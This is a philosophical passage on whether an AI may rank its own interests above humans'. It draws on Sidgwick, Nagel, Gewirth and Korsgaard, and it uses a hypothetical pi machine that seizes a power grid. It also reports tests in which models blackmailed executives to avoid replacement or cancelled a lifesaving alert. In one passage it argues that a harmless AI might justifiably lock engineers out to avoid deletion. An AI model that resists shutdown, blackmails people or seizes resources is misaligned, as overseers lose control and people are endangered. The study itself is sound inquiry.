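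Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of human chauvinism by saying that they care about minds of every kind, including minds that run on computers and have values very unlike ours. They think humanity should build superintelligence one day, but that one built soon would probably not create a future worth having. It might not be conscious. Even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds, and it might prevent alien civilisations from developing. Soares illustrates this with a story about an AI that kills everyone on Earth and fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody watches.

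This is a good reply to people who assume that a more intelligent successor would be a better one. But it depends on a prediction about which systems people will build, so it would not apply to an AI that was conscious, generous and likely to create billions of happy lives. Yudkowsky and Soares have a further objection that covers this case. They think wiping out humanity would be a tragedy in its own right, and they compare killing everyone who stands in the way of one's vision of the future to the behaviour of a supervillain.

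## Whether an agent is justified in ranking itself above others

An AI that puts itself ahead of humans need not believe that it is superior to them. Suppose that during a blackout an AI keeps its own servers running instead of a hospital. If someone asked it why, it might give any of three answers:

- *Instrumental value:* "I am useful to my goal." The AI protects itself as a carpenter protects a saw.
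- *Special concern:* "My good matters more to me." The AI wants its own existence to go well, and gives this more weight than it gives to the lives of others.
- *Higher rank:* "I matter more, from anyone's point of view." The AI thinks that even the patients should agree that it came first.

One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the AI would accept being replaced. Suppose engineers could switch off the pi machine and use its hardware for a new one that would calculate twice as many digits. If the pi machine values itself only as a means of calculating pi, it should agree. An AI with special concern for itself might refuse, while recognising that the new machine would have the same kind of reason to want the hardware. An AI that claimed higher rank would expect the engineers to keep it and to recognise that they should. Only this last AI expects others to share its view of its own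 worth, so only it has to justify that view to them.

### The point of view of the universe

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) argued for impartiality between people by comparing it with prudence. A prudent person doesn't care less about a pain merely because it will come next year. We form an idea of what is good for a person on the whole by comparing the good and bad at different times in their life, and we form an idea of universal good in the same way, by comparing the good of different individuals. Sidgwick thought it self-evident that from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", no individual's good is more important than anyone else's, unless there are special grounds for expecting more good in one case than in the other.

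Sidgwick also held that if it would be wrong for B to treat A in some way, it can't be right for A to treat B that way merely because they are two different individuals. Their natures or circumstances must differ in a way that gives a reasonable ground for the difference in treatment. He admitted that people can rarely work out what to do from this principle. Its main effect is to put the burden of proof on a person who treats others in a way he would complain of if they did the same to him.

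An AI that claims higher rank can't meet this burden by saying "I am this system and you are not", because everyone can say the same. It might point to its greater capability, as people who think moral status comes in degrees do. But then its claim applies equally to any being with that much capability, including beings that nobody has built yet.

Some philosophers doubt that anybody can take the universe's point of view. Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, objects that this point of view separates the justification of an act from the dispositions that make up a person's moral identity. This objection doesn't help the AI, because if there is no such point of view, nothing can be more important from it. But humans could also no longer argue to the AI that they and it are equally important from that point of view.

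### One person among others

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel (1979), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how we understand other minds. He argued that we do so by generalising the idea of a point of view and thinking of our own as one among many. He compared this to thinking of space as having no centre. A complete account of the world's minds would likewise not mark any mind as more important just because it is one's own.

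He had made a bolder claim in his 1970 book *The Possibility of Altruism*. Thomas explains in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest* that the book's central argument is that people who refuse to be moved by moral considerations implicitly commit themselves to a kind of solipsism, the belief that one's own mind is the only real one. To avoid this, they have to see themselves as merely one person among others who are equally real. As Korsgaard describes the next step, if something is good *for me* to have, we must regard my having it as good *absolutely*. Everyone then has some reason to want me to have it, and I have the same kind of reason to want good things for everyone else.

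This argument seems to prove too much. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* describes someone who thinks of himself as "me" and of other people as "someone". He could sympathize strongly with them and have a vivid sense that they are real. He would not be a solipsist, but he still wouldn't have reached the impersonal altruism that the argument was meant to establish. Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, argues that the argument fails and that any argument of its kind must fail. Thomas wants to revive the argument, which he says its inventor abandoned.

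By 1979, Nagel no longer tried to show that anyone was inconsistent. He imagined a man in hospital with severe burns who understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, but asks how the pain of the man in the next bed could give him any reason to want that man to have one. Nagel called the question crazy, because the other man's pain is just as awful and that is the reason. It is logically possible that pain is bad only for the person who feels it, but he thought believing this would require a very strange picture of the world. In his view, the man in Hume's example who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger doesn't contradict himself, but is still unreasonable.

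The burn patient knows what pain is like, which makes it hard for him to deny that his neighbour's pain matters. A machine that has never felt anything has no such starting point. The pi machine cares about digits, but Nagel doesn't think that every concern gives other people a reason to share it. He saw no appeal in running a marathon, for example. He didn't think marathon runners were irrational, but he could understand their reasons only from within a system of values alien to him. He also warned against turning personal tastes and prejudices into "cosmic values". An AI would make this mistake if it claimed that the universe needed more digits of pi, or needed the AI itself because it calculates them.

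### A judge in its own cause

An AI might still conclude, after careful reasoning, that it ranks above humans, but it may have reason to doubt that conclusion. Sidgwick observed that most people want superiority and esteem so much that arrogance is far more common than excessive humility. Nagel noted that people disagree most, even about facts, when the answer affects their strong interests, and that this is true throughout ethics. An AI might not care about esteem, but if concluding that it ranks above humans would give it control of a power grid, for example, it has an interest in reaching that conclusion.

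Bayes' theorem shows how much this could matter. In an invented example, there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI's interests really should come first. If they should, it will reach that verdict 95 per cent of the time. If they shouldn't, it will reach the same verdict by mistake with probability *f*. Once it has reached the verdict, the probability that it is right is

0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × *f*)

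The answer is about 68 per cent for an unbiased AI that makes this mistake only 5 per cent of the time, and about 12 per cent for a biased AI that makes it 80 per cent of the time. The biased AI therefore learns almost nothing from its own verdict.

The AI could reply that, whatever it tells other people, it has every reason to keep its own beliefs accurate, since mistakes would make it worse at achieving its goals. That may be true, but a biased AI would also find its own reasoning convincing, so it would need a check that doesn't depend on its own judgment. Others can test its claim to be better at physics, but it is much harder to see what test could show that it deserves the hospital's electricity.

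It doesn't follow that the AI should assume it is worth less than it thinks. Sidgwick said that people accept, on reflection, that it can't be good to overestimate or underestimate one's own powers. An AI's verdict that humans always come first would also be weak evidence if developers had trained it to say so. Humans, too, are judging their own case. The philosopher Pär Segerdahl distinguishes a self-assertive intelligence, which never sees itself as the problem, from one that examines itself. He finds the self-assertive kind in people who respond to the threat of AI with "Humanity first!"

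An AI has a further reason to doubt that it matters more than others if rival systems can make the same claim. Suppose each of ten AI systems, built by different companies, concludes on the same grounds that it matters more than everyone else. At most one can be right, so an AI with nothing to distinguish its case from the other nine should put its chance of being right at no more than 10 per cent.

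If each of the ten claimed only special concern for itself, they could all be right. Nagel gives the example of an outcome that is in Jones's interest but against Smith's. If everyone has reason to want what is in their own interest, Jones has a reason to want the outcome and Smith has the same reason to want to prevent it. Each can accept that the other's reason is genuine. Unlike claims to higher rank, these agent-relative reasons conflict only in practice.

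### The successor test

An AI that was clearly more capable than the other nine could say that this set it apart. It would then be relying on a general rule. If *c*(*x*) is how capable *x* is, the rule is:

If *c*(*x*) > *c*(*y*), then *x* may displace *y*.

The rule that allows the AI to displace humans also allows the next, more capable system to displace the AI. By Sidgwick's principle, the AI can't accept the first result and reject the second merely because it would be the loser. If there were a 50 per cent chance each year that someone would build a more capable system, the AI would keep its privileged position for two years on average.

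If the AI wants to displace humans because they are less capable, but also claims a right not to be displaced by a more capable successor, it contradicts itself. It could avoid the contradiction by adopting a different rule, such as that whoever already has power should keep it, but humans could have used that rule against the AI. It could also claim that the threshold for moral status lies above humans but below itself. Since the AI would benefit from putting the threshold exactly there, it should suspect that it did so for that reason.

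An AI could also accept the result, consistently believing that it may displace humans and that its successor may displace it. It might benefit from a rule permitting displacement. Kant had argued that nobody can rationally will a world in which people never help each other, since everyone may need help one day. Sidgwick replied that a strong man might weigh the chances of life and decide that he and others like him would do better if everyone looked after themselves. An AI could reason similarly. If it gained 100 units a year during a two-year lead under a rule permitting displacement, it could expect 200 in total. If a rule against displacement gave it 5 units a year for 20 years, it would get only 100, so it should prefer the first rule, even though that rule will eventually allow someone to remove it.

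An AI that accepts the rule also doesn't have to wait for its successor. The rule allows it to displace humans to stop them from building one, which is the motive Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have. So an AI could pass the successor test and be more dangerous to humans because it had considered the test.

The AI could also stop claiming that capability gives it any right. It could say that it has reason to keep itself running, that its successor may have reason to remove it, and that humans have reason to stop them both. This position is consistent, just as two chess players can each have a reason to win. But an AI that takes it is no longer trying to show humans that they should yield, because it accepts that they have their own reasons to resist.

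Even then, an agent-relative reason to pursue a goal might not justify every means. Nagel describes agent-relative reasons that come from other people's claims, such as the claim that I should not break my promises to them or violate their rights. He was not sure that such reasons exist, but if they do, they limit what I may do both for my own projects and for the general good. The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive such rights from the claims that every agent has to make for itself.

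### What a rational egoist can still say

Sidgwick admitted that his argument works only against an egoist who claims that his own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, perhaps because nature designed him to seek it. We can reply that someone else's equal happiness must be just as good. But an egoist may say only that his own happiness is the end that *he* ought to pursue, and Sidgwick saw no way to argue him out of that. The distinction between one individual and another is fundamental, and Sidgwick didn't see how anyone could prove that an agent must not treat it as fundamental in deciding what to aim at.

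Sidgwick thought it no less reasonable to aim at one's own happiness than at happiness in general. He called this the "dualism of the practical reason". When the two aims conflict, reason seems to support both. He thought morality would be completely rational only if someone could show that the two aims always coincide. He argued that experience doesn't show this, though it would be true if a God rewarded people for promoting the general happiness.

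Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, looked for a weakness in the egoist's position. He compared three theories of what people have most reason to do:

| Theory | Must an agent be impartial between people? | Must it be impartial between times? |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial benevolence | Yes | Yes |
| Self-interest Theory | No | Yes |
| Present-aim Theory | No | No |

On the Self-interest Theory, reason requires each person to make their own life go as well as possible, counting all parts of it equally. On the Present-aim Theory, what people have most reason to do depends on what they want at the time, though the version Parfit takes most seriously excludes irrational desires. He thinks the Self-interest Theory is an unstable mixture of the Present-aim Theory and impartial morality. When a moralist asks an egoist why he favors himself though he is only one person among many, the egoist can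 answer that he is deciding as that one person. But when he is asked to make a sacrifice for his own distant future, he can similarly answer that he is deciding now, not from the point of view of his whole life. If he can give special weight to himself, it is hard to see why he can't also give special weight to the present.

Adams (1989) doubts that the egoist has to explain the difference. People who find the Self-interest Theory plausible may simply think that a person's relation to his own future has special importance. Adams points out that Parfit likewise gives no argument for his own view that pain matters to what we have reason to do in a way that the smell of eucalyptus perhaps does not.

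Even if Parfit's objection succeeds, the AI need not become impartial, because it could adopt the Present-aim Theory and pursue whatever it wants now. Parfit says that caring more about what happens to oneself, or about the success of one's own aims, is not irrational merely because it is partial. Some partial concerns could still be irrational for another reason, as he thought indifference to pain on future Tuesdays was.

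Special concern for oneself also requires a self, and for software it may be unclear what that is. Sidgwick noticed that if a self is only a connected series of experiences, as Hume thought, we can ask why one part of the series should care more about its other parts than about anyone else's experiences. *Personal identity and the irrelevance of self-interest* argues that nobody can rationally give their own interests special weight, using cases in which personal identity seems to break down. For people these cases are mostly imaginary, but an AI could copy itself onto two machines and delete the original. If there is no answer to which copy's interests are its own, giving its own interests special weight is a poor guide to what it should do. An AI that cared only about a project would not have this problem, since both copies could work on the project.

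Parfit later argued in *Conflicting reasons* (2016) that we can compare self-interested and impartial reasons, but only imprecisely. He thought people often have sufficient reason to do what is better for themselves even if it makes things go worse overall, but that impartial moral reasons decisively outweigh many self-interested ones. If he is right, an AI is permitted to keep some of its electricity when others could use it slightly better, but the same reasoning probably would not permit it to kill eight billion people to get more.

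### An AI that claims no worth for itself

All these arguments are about agents that think they matter. The pi machine doesn't claim to matter to anyone, including itself, so it could accept that it is merely one agent among others and keep planning to seize the grid.

An AI that values itself only as a means to its goal can be more dangerous than a selfish one. Suppose an AI can either calculate 10 trillion digits of pi within its electricity ration or launch an attack that is certain to destroy it but will leave behind a simpler machine able to calculate 1,000 trillion. An AI that cared mostly about its own survival would refuse to attack, but one that cared only about the number of digits would go ahead, because its own destruction would matter to it only if fewer digits resulted. So even if an AI sincerely said that it was worth nothing compared with humans, we would still need to know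 what it wanted and what it would do to people to get it.

An AI might instead claim that its *goal* matters from anyone's point of view, even though the AI itself doesn't. It would have to justify this claim, just as an AI that claims higher rank has to justify its rank. Someone who campaigns to end a disease could probably do that, but it is hard to see how the pi machine could. The machine doesn't need to, however, because it can pursue digits without thinking that anyone else should want them.

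### When impartiality favours the AI

Humans who appeal to impartiality have to accept it when it goes against them. Sidgwick thought it arbitrary to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being, so if an AI can feel pleasure, its pleasure counts. His principle also makes an exception when one individual would get more good than another, which covers Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries. If the AI were one, giving it the hospital's electricity might be better from the point of view of the universe, and the AI could conclude this without ranking its own happiness above an equal amount of the patients'.

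Sidgwick explained that the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham's slogan, "everybody to count for one, and nobody for more than one", is about equality in happiness rather than in money, land or power. On his view, equality helps us choose between ways of distributing the same total amount of happiness. If B would get more happiness from money, land or power than A, utilitarians should give them to B, however unequal the result. The slogan therefore doesn't promise equal shares, although people sometimes take it to.

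Sidgwick gave a practical reason for leaving people to run their own lives. People generally know their own needs better than others do, and they work harder when they benefit from the work. An impartial AI might therefore do more good by letting humans keep what they have and decide how to use it. But this reason depends on humans knowing their own needs better than the AI does, and it would not protect them from a super-beneficiary. Like the islanders, they would have to appeal to rights for that protection.

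## Whether consistency obliges an agent to respect humans

Sidgwick could not argue with an egoist who says only that his own happiness is the end *he* ought to pursue, because such an egoist makes no claim that others could use against him. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose, including this egoist, has to claim certain rights and then has to grant the same rights to every other agent. If he was right, an AI that killed humans or took control of their lives would contradict itself, whatever its goal. Unlike an agreement for mutual advantage, this protection would not depend on humans having anything to trade.

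### Gewirth's argument, line by line

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, Gewirth considered what an agent must accept from its own point of view. He did not try to derive rights from the mere fact that someone is an agent, since Hume's followers hold that no "ought" follows from an "is". The table applies each line to the pi machine.

| The agent's line | The pi machine's version |
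|---|---|
| I act for a purpose | I choose my actions to get more digits of pi |
| I regard the purpose as good | More digits are worth having |
| Freedom and well-being are necessary for all my action | Whatever I aim at, I need electricity, working hardware and control over what I do |
| So I must claim a right to them | Nobody should cut my power or tamper with my programs |
| My ground is that I am an agent with purposes | I would need these things whatever my purpose was |
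| So every such agent has that right | The engineers and residents have purposes too, so I should not take away what they need |

In the second line, "good" means only "worth achieving by the agent's own standards." A burglar regards a successful burglary as good in this sense, so the machine can accept the line without holding any moral views.

Freedom means controlling one's actions by one's own informed and unforced choice, which violence, coercion and deception can prevent. Well-being has three levels. The basic level is what an agent needs to act at all, which for a human includes life, health, food and shelter. The next is keeping the abilities one has, which theft and broken promises can reduce. The highest is gaining new abilities, for example through education. For the pi machine, the equivalents at the three levels might be power and working hardware, protection from sabotage, and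 faster processors.

The right in the fourth line is self-interested, because the machine claims it only to protect its own ability to act. The claim becomes moral in the last line, once the machine has identified what the right is based on. Having purposes is enough for the right, though the machine might prefer to base it on its great intelligence. A much less intelligent machine with a purpose would also need electricity and would have to make the same claim. The engineers have purposes, so they have the right too.

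Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires agents to respect the rights to freedom and well-being of everyone their actions affect, as well as their own. Strictly speaking, he argued only that every rational agent must *hold* that all agents have these rights. He thought this made no practical difference, because a rational agent ought to do whatever it must logically accept that it ought to do.

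The principle would forbid an AI to exterminate humans or rule them by force. When rights conflict, Gewirth gave priority to whatever agents need most in order to act. If residents would die of heat without electricity, their claim to it outranks the AI's claim to use it for faster calculation. But this ranking can also favour the AI. Gewirth held that a state may tax wealthy people to pay for poor people's health care. If the AI is an agent and could not survive without a little power, it could similarly claim electricity that residents would otherwise use to heat their swimming pools.

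The machine could also object if engineers switched it off. Gewirth allowed force against agents who violate other people's rights, as long as it is no more than necessary. Engineers could therefore shut down a machine that was attacking the city. But if they tried to delete a harmless AI agent because a newer model was cheaper, the agent might be justified in locking them out of the data centre. The principle gives humans and AI agents equal protection, so it cannot guarantee that humans stay in charge.

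### A proof checked by computer

Philosophers have disputed Gewirth's argument for decades, and it is long enough that a gap could go unnoticed. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) translates the argument into formal logic and checks it with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies every step of a proof. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller published a first version, *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, in 2018 and added a proof of a stronger conclusion in April 2019.

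Ordinary logic has no symbol for "ought", so they used a deontic logic, which is a logic of obligation. In the one they chose, an obligation can depend on a condition:

O⟨φ | σ⟩ means that φ ought to be the case, given σ.

This notation can express duties that arise only when someone breaks another duty, such as a duty to apologise for breaking a promise. Simpler deontic logics produce paradoxes in such cases.

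Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also needed to say in what sense Gewirth's conclusion is necessary, since he argues in the first person and no particular agent had to exist. They used the philosopher David Kaplan's work on words like "I" and "now", whose reference depends on who is speaking and when. "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, even though the speaker could have been somewhere else. Such a sentence is *indexically valid*, meaning that it is true from every speaker's standpoint in that speaker's own world. This is a weaker condition than being true in every possible world. They proved that, from every standpoint, every agent with purposes has a right to freedom and well-being.

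The main steps of the proof are:

1. If an agent acts on a purpose, that purpose is good for it.
2. If a purpose is good for an agent, so is whatever it needs for that purpose.
3. Every agent needs freedom and well-being for every purpose. Its own freedom and well-being are therefore good for it, almost by definition.
4. If something is possible and is good for an agent almost by definition, it ought to be the case.
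5. If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible.
6. Something is possible exactly when nobody interferes with it. So it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with the agent's freedom and well-being, which is what a right to them means.

The annotated proof file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, separates Gewirth's own premises from the extra ones the proof needed. The first two are Gewirth's. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added the fourth, which they call the weakest premise they could find that would make the proof work. They also added the fifth, the assumption about interference in the sixth, and an assumption that anything with purposes has them essentially.

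Isabelle can verify that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. The sixth step, for example, implies that an agent can lose the possibility of well-being only if someone interferes. This would mean that if a drought left a village without food, someone must be interfering with the villagers. A better definition might avoid this problem.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller showed that their assumptions are consistent with one another by using a second program to find a model in which they are all true. That model contains only one individual, so there is nobody else whose rights the individual could violate. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they did not aim to defend Gewirth, but they have made it easier to see where a critic must disagree, because anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject an assumption, a definition or the logic itself.

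### Resting AI safety on the principle

The mathematician András Kornai proposed in 2014 that the principle could keep advanced AI safe. Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, developed the idea as an alternative to aligning AI with human values. People disagree about values, so developers have no clear target. A more capable system is also better at escaping external limits. Kornai and colleagues therefore want safety to depend on the system's ability to reason, which grows as the system becomes more capable. If no good reasoner can consistently deny the principle, better reasoners should be safer.

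They say that "much remains to be done" and describe a large part of their proposal as a research plan. Their long-term goal is a system that finds the principle so compelling that it cannot depart from it. The main obstacle, which they call Hume's problem, is whether the system's deductions would control its actions. They expect a strong AI to combine a theorem prover with parts trained by optimisation, and these parts could conflict. In humans, involuntary drives can override decisions, which is why nobody can commit suicide by holding their breath.

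Kornai and colleagues don't think this problem has an easy solution. They propose testing different designs in a closed environment where a system can only prove theorems. The systems would progress from manipulating formulas to mathematical proofs and finally to moral reasoning, although the moral problems listed in the paper have no generally accepted solutions. This environment seems safer than the outside world, but tests on a system that has no opportunity to seize a power grid can't show that the principle would stop it from doing so.

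The principle could also constrain an AI that does not accept it. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes a separate program that checks an AI's proposed actions against explicit ethical or legal rules before the AI carries them out. One of the paper's case studies is the Gewirth proof. But such a checker is an external limit, and Kornai and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on external limits because a capable AI may find a way round them.

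### From needing something to having a right to it

Deryck Beyleveld, who wrote a book defending Gewirth's argument, acknowledges in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (2012) that the argument has met "widespread scepticism". The step most open to doubt is the fourth line, where an agent moves from needing freedom and well-being to claiming a right to them.

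Suppose two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that can keep only one of them afloat. Each needs it to ever do anything again, but can fight for it without thinking that the other ought to let go.

Gewirth argued that an agent must claim a right to freedom and well-being, because otherwise it would have to find losing them acceptable, which no agent can do. But suppose two sailors are clinging to a plank that can hold only one. Each can find drowning unacceptable, in the sense that he will do everything he can to prevent it, without thinking that the other wrongs him by holding on.

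The difficulty is that "should" in "others should not interfere with me" is ambiguous. It may mean only that interference would be bad for my purposes. The pi machine can say this truthfully, but when it extends the claim to everyone, it accepts only that interference would be bad for each agent's purposes, which it can believe and still seize the grid. If "should" instead means that other agents have a reason not to interfere, the last line does protect humans, but the machine's need for electricity is no longer enough to establish the fourth line.

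In the computer-checked version, this change happens at the fourth step. The formula for obligation doesn't specify an agent, whereas the formula for goodness specifies the agent for whom something is good. An egoist would accept that his freedom is good for him but deny that it therefore *ought to be the case* that he has it.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) offers an argument that does not rely on the claim to a right. If my reasons justify interfering with your plans, you would be justified in interfering with mine if you had the same reasons. By acting on those reasons, I endorse interference with my own plans, so in effect I decide not to do what I have decided to do. In this version, stopping an unethical plan does not violate anyone's autonomy, so engineers could still switch off a machine that was trying to seize the grid.

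This argument has a similar gap. The machine could claim that its reason to take the grid is merely agent-relative and accept that the residents have their own reasons to stop it. It would contradict itself only if it also thought that nobody may resist an act that someone has good reasons to perform.

### Whether an AI acts for purposes

Gewirth's argument applies only to agents that make unforced choices and regard their purposes as worth achieving. It doesn't apply to a thermostat, which turns on the heating without regarding warmth as good. The pi machine is harder to classify because it compares plans and picks the one with the highest expected number of digits. We might describe this as regarding digits as good, but the machine might only be calculating a number for each plan, without judging anything worthwhile.

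It is also unclear whether the machine makes unforced choices. Gewirth says a person with a compulsive obsession may lack freedom, because the obsession can interfere with informed and unforced choice. A machine that cannot stop pursuing digits, whatever it learns, seems similar. It can still choose between ways of getting electricity, so a defender of Gewirth might say it is free enough to be an agent. But if it is not an agent in his sense, his argument gives it no reason for restraint, even though it may be just as capable of seizing the grid.

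An AI's needs may also differ from ours. An AI that has many copies, or is willing to let another system finish its work, may have little need to survive. Gewirth could answer that it needs power and control for as long as it is acting. But it might then have to claim only a few minutes of undisturbed running, which seems a weak basis for granting humans a right to their whole lives. A defender would say that the right is to whatever an agent needs to act, and that humans need more.

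### Noticing the contradiction and caring about it

If the pi machine qualifies as an agent and understands the argument, it could become consistent either by granting humans their rights or by withdrawing its own claim to a right. Gewirth thought that no agent could withdraw that claim, but the machine could guard its power supply without having any opinion about whether it or anyone else has a right to electricity.

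Even if the machine did contradict itself, it would need a motive to remove the contradiction. It corrects its mistakes about power stations because they reduce the number of digits it calculates. If respecting human rights meant calculating far fewer digits, it would have reason to leave the contradiction alone, just as Bostrom thought an agent might tolerate incoherent beliefs that did it little harm.

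Kornai and colleagues expect more rational systems to be both safer and more capable. That would be true if tolerating this contradiction made a system worse at other tasks, but it might not, since many people with inconsistent moral views are excellent engineers.

Gewirth could say that a machine that ignored the contradiction would be irrational, however successful it was. If his argument is sound, that is a good answer to anyone who thinks rationality *justifies* seizing the grid, but it doesn't make the seizure any less likely.

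### Kant and Korsgaard on valuing rational nature

Kant had tried to reach a similar conclusion from what rational beings value. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he held that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. A passenger who uses a taxi driver to get home does not treat her merely as a means, because the driver has agreed to the trip for reasons of her own.

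Kant used "humanity" to mean the capacity to set ends by reason, so his formula of humanity would protect a rational AI as well as bind it. An AI that bought electricity from willing residents could comply with the formula, but one that cut off their power, or kept a few people captive in case their genes proved useful, would violate it. Kant argued for the formula on the basis that every rational being necessarily regards its own existence as an end in itself, on a ground that applies equally to all other rational beings.

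Korsgaard, who thinks instrumental reason also depends on a commitment to one's ends, turned this into an argument that anyone who values anything must value rational nature. Her version in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) is roughly as follows:

1. A reflective agent doesn't simply act on its desires. It has to decide whether a desire gives it a reason.
2. It decides by relying on some description under which it values itself, such as being a parent or a scientist.
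3. It can give up any one of these identities, but if it gave up all of them it would have no reasons to do anything.
4. It needs some such identity because it is a reflective, rational being. So if it values anything, it must value itself as a rational being.
5. Reasons are public and agents can share them, so it must value rational nature in others too.

One objection to the fourth step is that the source of something's value need not have the same kind of value. A parliament makes laws valid, but it is not a valid law. Korsgaard could answer that if an agent thought its rational nature was worthless, it would have no basis for treating its choices as reasons.

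The fifth step is harder to defend, because an agent might think that its own rational nature is valuable to it and that yours is valuable to you. Korsgaard compares reasons to the meanings of words, which cannot be private to one speaker. She thinks that if you are tormenting a stranger and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, you can't hear his words as mere noise, and in understanding them you acknowledge a reason to stop. But someone can understand why a victim wants him to stop and still carry on, as Gibbard's coherent Caligula would.

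The pi machine would not reach even the second step, because it never considers whether its desire for digits gives it a reason to act. Korsgaard's argument applies better to an AI that reflects on its goals, like the one Petersen describes in his argument from coherence.

### Declining to be an agent

Defenders of Korsgaard might say that a machine that never reflects on its desires is not really an agent. But if agency requires that much, one can ask why anyone should want to be an agent. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, used this question to object to constitutivism, a family of views that try to ground norms in what makes something an action or an agent (Enoch 2011, *Shmagency revisited*).

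Korsgaard holds that the aim of acting is to make oneself a unified agent. Enoch imagines someone who replies that he is happy to be a "shmagent", a being very similar to an agent but without that aim. Enoch argues that the rules of agency bind us only if we have a reason to be agents, and that those rules can't provide this reason, just as the rules of chess don't give anyone a reason to play.

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency is unlike chess because we can't step outside it to ask whether to take part. Playing any game is an exercise of agency, and so is asking for reasons. Even a person considering suicide weighs the reasons for and against it, as agents do. So someone who argues that he would rather be a shmagent is already an agent. Ferrero accepts that some beings could be truly indifferent to the standards of agency, but thinks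 they pose no challenge to the theory. If one happened to utter Enoch's objection, it would matter no more than if a parrot recited it.

Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, agrees that the objection fails but denies that agency is inescapable, since people escape it whenever they fall asleep. He argues that having to act first in order to deliberately stop being an agent doesn't make agency inescapable, just as having to do something in his office before he can leave it doesn't trap him there.

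His own reply is that only beings that can act on the basis of reasoning have reasons. In his view, squirrels don't do things for reasons, so it makes no sense to ask what reasons they have. An agent can use the norms of agency to answer whether it should remain an agent. Even if a being that isn't an agent could somehow ask, its question would not be about reasons for action.

*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that no existing reply adequately explains what is wrong with Enoch's objection, and Leffler thinks the objection remains a significant problem for constitutivism.

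Even if the replies succeed, they offer little safety. An AI as indifferent to the standards of agency as a parrot might still be able to take over a power grid. Ferrero sees no reason to expect such beings to behave much like agents. AI may be an exception, because developers train systems to produce plans and arguments like those of human agents. On Silverstein's view, a system that wasn't an agent would have no reason to spare humans or to kill them, so nothing would justify its killing them.

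Neither reply shows that the standards of agency include respect for others. Ferrero explicitly leaves aside whether anyone can derive substantive norms from agency. Silverstein illustrates his reply with a hypothetical theory in which agents always aim at their own pleasure. If that theory were true, the authority of agency would support selfishness.

### Humans who are not agents

If rights depend on agency, they may not cover every human. A newborn baby, a patient in a coma and someone with very advanced dementia don't act for purposes in Gewirth's sense. His principle applies to *prospective* agents, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that these include people we can expect to act in the future. That would cover a healthy baby and a patient likely to wake up, but it wouldn't seem to cover someone whose dementia will only get worse or a baby with a fatal illness.

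Gewirth's argument may not cover even a healthy newborn. In the argument, an agent claims a right because it has purposes, and a newborn may not have any yet. If expected future purposes are enough, an AI could make the same case for a half-built successor.

A defender might give partial rights to humans who have some of an agent's abilities. Ferrero notes that children become full agents gradually, so partial rights might suit them better than getting full rights all at once on a particular birthday. But if rights increase with ability, an AI could ask why they should stop increasing at the human level, as Kagan asks about moral status.

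Babies could also be protected indirectly, because other people's purposes include looking after them. An AI that killed a couple's baby would destroy something central to their lives. But this argument makes the killing a wrong against the parents rather than the baby, and it would not protect an orphan nobody knew about.

Korsgaard later offered more direct protection in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), arguing that in valuing themselves, people also value beings for whom things can be good or bad, including other animals. Her argument would protect babies and people with dementia regardless of their ability to reason. But it assumes agents who care about their own good as living creatures. An AI for which nothing could go well or badly would have no such concern to extend to humans.

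## What current AI models do and say when human interests oppose theirs

Researchers have tested what language models do when people stand between them and a goal, such as whether a model will threaten someone to avoid being replaced. Other tests make the model choose between outcomes that are good for humans and outcomes that are good for AI systems. A model could do badly on the first kind of test and well on the second because, like the pi machine, it could treat people as obstacles without rating them as worth less.

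Several things can cause a model to harm someone in a test. The model may have worked out that harm was the best means to its goal, in which case the harm should become rarer when it no longer helps the model. It may have imitated the many stories in which machines turn on their makers, in which case the harm should depend on how closely the situation resembles a familiar story. Or the researchers may have left it no other way to follow the prompt, in which case a small change to the instructions should make a large difference. These explanations can overlap, since a model may imitate a character who reasons about means and ends.

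### Blackmail and a life at stake

The best-known test of how models act is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In its main scenario, a model read a fictional company's emails and learned that the company was about to replace it and that an executive was having an affair. The model could then threaten to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the replacement.

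Lynch and colleagues tested 16 AI models. In a summary quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic says that models from every developer sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent.

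In the most extreme scenario, an executive was stuck in a room with falling oxygen and temperature, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. According to *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a later paper on AI agents that cover up crimes, the model often chose the lethal option. Anthropic itself called this set-up "extremely contrived".

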